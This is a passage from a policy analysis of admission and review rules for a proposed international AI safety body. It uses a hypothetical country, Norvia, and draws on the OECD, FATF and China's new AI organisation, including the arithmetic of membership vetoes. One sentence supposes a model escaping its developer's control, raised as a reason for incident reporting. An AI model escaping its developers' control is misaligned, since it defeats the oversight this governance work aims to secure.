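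| Legal powers | The regulator can stop a training run or a release | In a rehearsal, a stop order takes effect within a day | Pass |

Norvia passes four committees and nine of the ten tests. It fails on compute because its companies have bought 46,000 chips and the inspectors can find only 40,000. The missing 6,000 chips are 13% of those bought, enough to fill six data centres of the size at which Trager and colleagues suggested requiring a licence.

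The country has nine passes out of ten, but the missing chips are a reason to doubt one of them. If a company is using the chips to train an unregistered model, the national evaluator will never test that model, however well it tests the ones it knows about. The committees therefore should not simply add up passes. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* handles a similar problem by placing countries in tiers according to which combinations of indicators they meet, so that a strength on one indicator does not automatically make up for a weakness on another.

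There may be an innocent explanation. Suppose Norvian dealers resold the chips abroad and the law did not require them to record it. The committee can then tell Norvia exactly what to do: register resales, trace the 6,000 chips and allow a second count. The other members can see whether it has done so.

### Reform before entry, or provisional membership

Under the OECD's procedure, Norvia could not join until the compute committee was satisfied. An AI body should threaten to delay entry only over the reforms that governments are most likely to abandon after joining. Judging by Colombia and Costa Rica, these probably include reforms to the regulator's budget and its power to stop a company. A country can adopt the latest version of a reporting form after it joins.

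However, keeping Norvia out entirely would also leave the other members without information about its laboratory. If a model there escaped its developer's control, they would want to know even if Norvia's chip register was incomplete.

Provisional membership could deal with this. Norvia would take on members' duties at once, including incident reports and inspections, but it would have no vote, just as OECD candidates have none. It would also have no access to the most sensitive test methods. The status could lapse after a year unless Norvia passed its second chip count.

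A government could get what it wants from provisional status and stop reforming. To prevent this, members would have to hold back the benefit it cares about most. If that is access to their markets or to advanced chips, as in the design by Trager and colleagues, a provisional member should get only part of it. If the main attraction is prestige, provisional membership may already be enough to satisfy the government, and a deadline will matter more.

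### A values test and China

An AI body that copied the OECD's requirement that members be like-minded would exclude China. Chinese developers are among the world's strongest, so the body's reviews would miss some of the models that most worry its members.

Values tests are common among existing AI bodies. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) compares 15 AI institutions and agreements. It found that those selecting members by shared values also put the most emphasis on rights and safety, while those open to all states were more inclined to emphasise sovereignty and development. Because there were only 15 cases, which the researchers chose and scored themselves, the comparison describes the field but does not prove that open membership weakens safety rules.

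China has since set up the organisation they were studying, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Magliveras notes that membership is open to every state and that the agreement sets no criteria for it. The Council therefore approves applications without a stated standard.

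Brazil and Indonesia are among the founders of China's new AI governing body, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Both are also candidates for the OECD, whose members may consider what candidates do in other international bodies. So far neither country has had to choose between the two organizations. A new AI body that demanded political loyalty might force them to choose, and could lose them as members.

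There is a serious argument for a values test. Trager and colleagues point out that like-minded states share information more readily and trust one another's judgement when they cannot share it. They also think a smaller group could start faster. A government that lets foreign experts examine its laboratories' security must trust those experts not to pass on what they find. The United States and China are unlikely to trust each other's officials in this way.

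A body could instead test only conduct that matters for AI safety. A member would have to admit inspectors, report incidents honestly, protect other members' secrets and never use a review to spy. China could pass or fail on its record. OpenAI said in May 2026 that it would support a global body led by the United States with China as a member, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China*. But China may not want to join a body led by its main rival.

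The narrower test still depends on trust. The firewall that Trager and colleagues propose works because each state's own regulator examines its laboratories. If other members do not believe that a regulator is independent of its government, they will want to see the laboratories for themselves, and the firewall will no longer protect the laboratories' secrets. Chip counts and joint tests on agreed models can reduce how much members have to take on trust, but they cannot eliminate the need for it.

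Trager and colleagues think states could use more than one arrangement. All states could accept a minimum set of standards while a smaller group shared more information and followed stricter rules. The minimum might cover incident reports, chip registers and the power to stop a training run. China and the United States could both belong to the wider group without either reading the other's security tests. Both already take part in the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Its first session, in July 2026, was the first AI forum to bring together all 193 UN members, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The Dialogue has no entry review, and Magliveras doubts it can produce binding rules.

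### The cost of unanimity

Suppose an AI body has 38 members, like the OECD, and each has a 1% chance of objecting to a candidate for reasons of its own. The chance that no member objects is 0.99³⁸, so the chance of at least one objection is about 32%. Under unanimity, nearly a third of candidates would fail even though each member was 99% likely to accept them. With 8 members, about 8% would fail.

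Relaxing the rule slightly makes a large difference:

| Rule with 38 members | Objections needed to block | Chance of a block |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 1 | 32% |
| All but one must agree | 2 | 5.5% |
| All but two must agree | 3 | 0.6% |
| Two-thirds must agree | 13 | Practically zero |

An objection could become more likely if the body's five committees also decided by consensus. If each government had an independent 1% chance of objecting to each decision, there would be 228 chances to object, and the probability of at least one objection would be about 90%.

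These numbers are correct only if members act independently, and governments don't. Allies consult one another, and members of the same bloc often vote the same way. If the 22 EU countries in the OECD always acted together, there would be only 17 separate decisions, and the chance of an objection would fall to about 16%. The five committees' decisions aren't independent either, because a government that accepts a candidate in one committee will probably accept it in the next.

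Other facts raise the figure. Some members are more likely to object than others. A country at odds with its neighbour might face a 50% chance of a veto from that neighbour alone, which would raise the total to about 66%. Unanimity also gives members another reason to object, because a government that can block a candidate can ask for something in return for its approval, as the United States did with Colombia.

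The calculation is therefore an illustration rather than a forecast. It shows how quickly small risks add up when every member has a veto, and why a rule that works for 8 founders may fail with 38 members.

### Supermajorities and reasons

A two-thirds rule would stop one government from blocking a candidate over a quarrel unrelated to AI, but a bloc could still do so. If the body had the same 38 members as the OECD, 13 votes would be enough to block, and the EU countries would have 22.

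It could also admit a country that an important member refuses to work with. If the state with the leading laboratories lost such a vote, it might withhold information or leave, and the body would be much less useful without it. Requiring approval from two-thirds of all members, including more than half of those with frontier developers, could reduce this risk. Trager and colleagues suggest a similar balance for their organisation's board, with places for whichever states are most advanced in AI at the time and a voice for the others.

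Members of China's new organisation try to reach consensus first. If they can't, they can decide by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting, provided two-thirds of all members attend. If all 29 signatories ratify, the quorum would be 20, and 14 votes could carry a decision if all 20 voted (Magliveras puts it at 13). But the agreement takes effect once three states ratify it, and the quorum would then be two. The first few members could therefore decide whether to admit many of the later ones.

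Another option is to keep the veto but make governments explain it. Indonesia's roadmap does not require an OECD member to explain why it refuses consent. In civil aviation, a state that departs from an international standard must notify the UN's aviation agency. Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, credits this rule with creating a habit of compliance, because states can see which others depart from the standards. The rule covers states' own conduct, not their objections to others, but publicity could also restrain the use of a veto.

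The body could give an objecting member 60 days to name the test that the candidate failed, the evidence and the remedy. This would be easy in Norvia's case, because the compute committee has already recorded all three. A government that objected because Norvia had voted against it at the UN would have no failed test to name.

A government determined to object would find a reason to write down, and some honest reasons are secret. An intelligence service might know that Norvia's army has the missing chips but be unable to reveal how it knows. Its government could brief the head of the organisation and a few cleared staff, as some governments do at the IAEA, and those officials could tell the other members whether the objection was about safety.

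Requiring written reasons for objections and allowing a vote when members can't agree work better together than either rule does alone. Members could seek unanimity for 60 days, giving written reasons for any objection, and then vote after considering those reasons. A good objection would probably persuade enough governments to block the candidate, while a bad one would fail and cause the objecting government some embarrassment. Large states may refuse to join a body that can outvote them on admissions. If so, the duty to give reasons is still worth having on its own, because it places little burden on them.

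Members also have less need for a veto over admissions if they can correct a mistaken one later. The OECD has no procedure for expelling a member. An AI body could suspend a member's vote and its access to sensitive information when a committee found a serious failure, and that member would have no vote on the suspension.

### Rechecking members

Colombia waited 56 months between its roadmap and its invitation. If a country had begun an equally long review in August 2023, when Trager and colleagues published their proposal, it would receive its invitation in April 2028. By then, hardly anyone would still be using the models that the reviewed rules were written for.

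The schedule for reviewing existing members matters even more. The FATF evaluates each country about every six years and gives it three years to fix its main failings before it risks being publicly named, according to AMLP Forum's *FATF's fifth round procedures introduce a risk-based, time-sensitive evaluation cycle*. If an AI body followed this schedule and reviewed a member in December 2026, the next full review would not take place until the end of 2032. The Responsible AI Institute's *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a model for the G7* recommends learning from the FATF but reports complaints that it sets too many requirements and is slow to respond to new kinds of crime.

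An AI body could avoid most of this delay by rechecking only the parts that change. The tests a regulator uses in a laboratory might need a new review every few months, but the law that lets it enter does not. Norvia's compute committee could repeat its chip count every year, and the evaluation committee could set a new joint test whenever it revised the technical annex.

Some events should also lead to an early re-review, whatever the calendar says:

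- a serious incident, or evidence that a company hid one;
- a new frontier developer, or a sudden rise in the country's computing power;
- a change in the law that weakens the regulator, or a large cut in its budget;
- a new standard that covers a risk the last review did not consider.

One committee could handle a re-review of this kind in two or three months, because it would already know the country and would be looking at only one question. It would need permanent staff, because delegates who meet three times a year would respond too slowly to an incident.

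A faster procedure has drawbacks. A regulator that spends its time answering reviewers has less time to oversee companies, and a committee that must finish in 60 days may accept an answer that lacks detail. Frequent changes to the tests would also give a government a fair excuse for failing them. The body could limit revisions to twice a year except in an emergency, and give members a fixed period to adapt to each one.

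Founding members need a review too, because the states with the leading laboratories would probably be among the founders of any body worth joining. If they exempted themselves, the committees would spend years examining countries like Norvia while the largest developers went unchecked. The founders could agree that each will take the same ten tests within two years, and that no founder may vote on new members until the committees have published its results.
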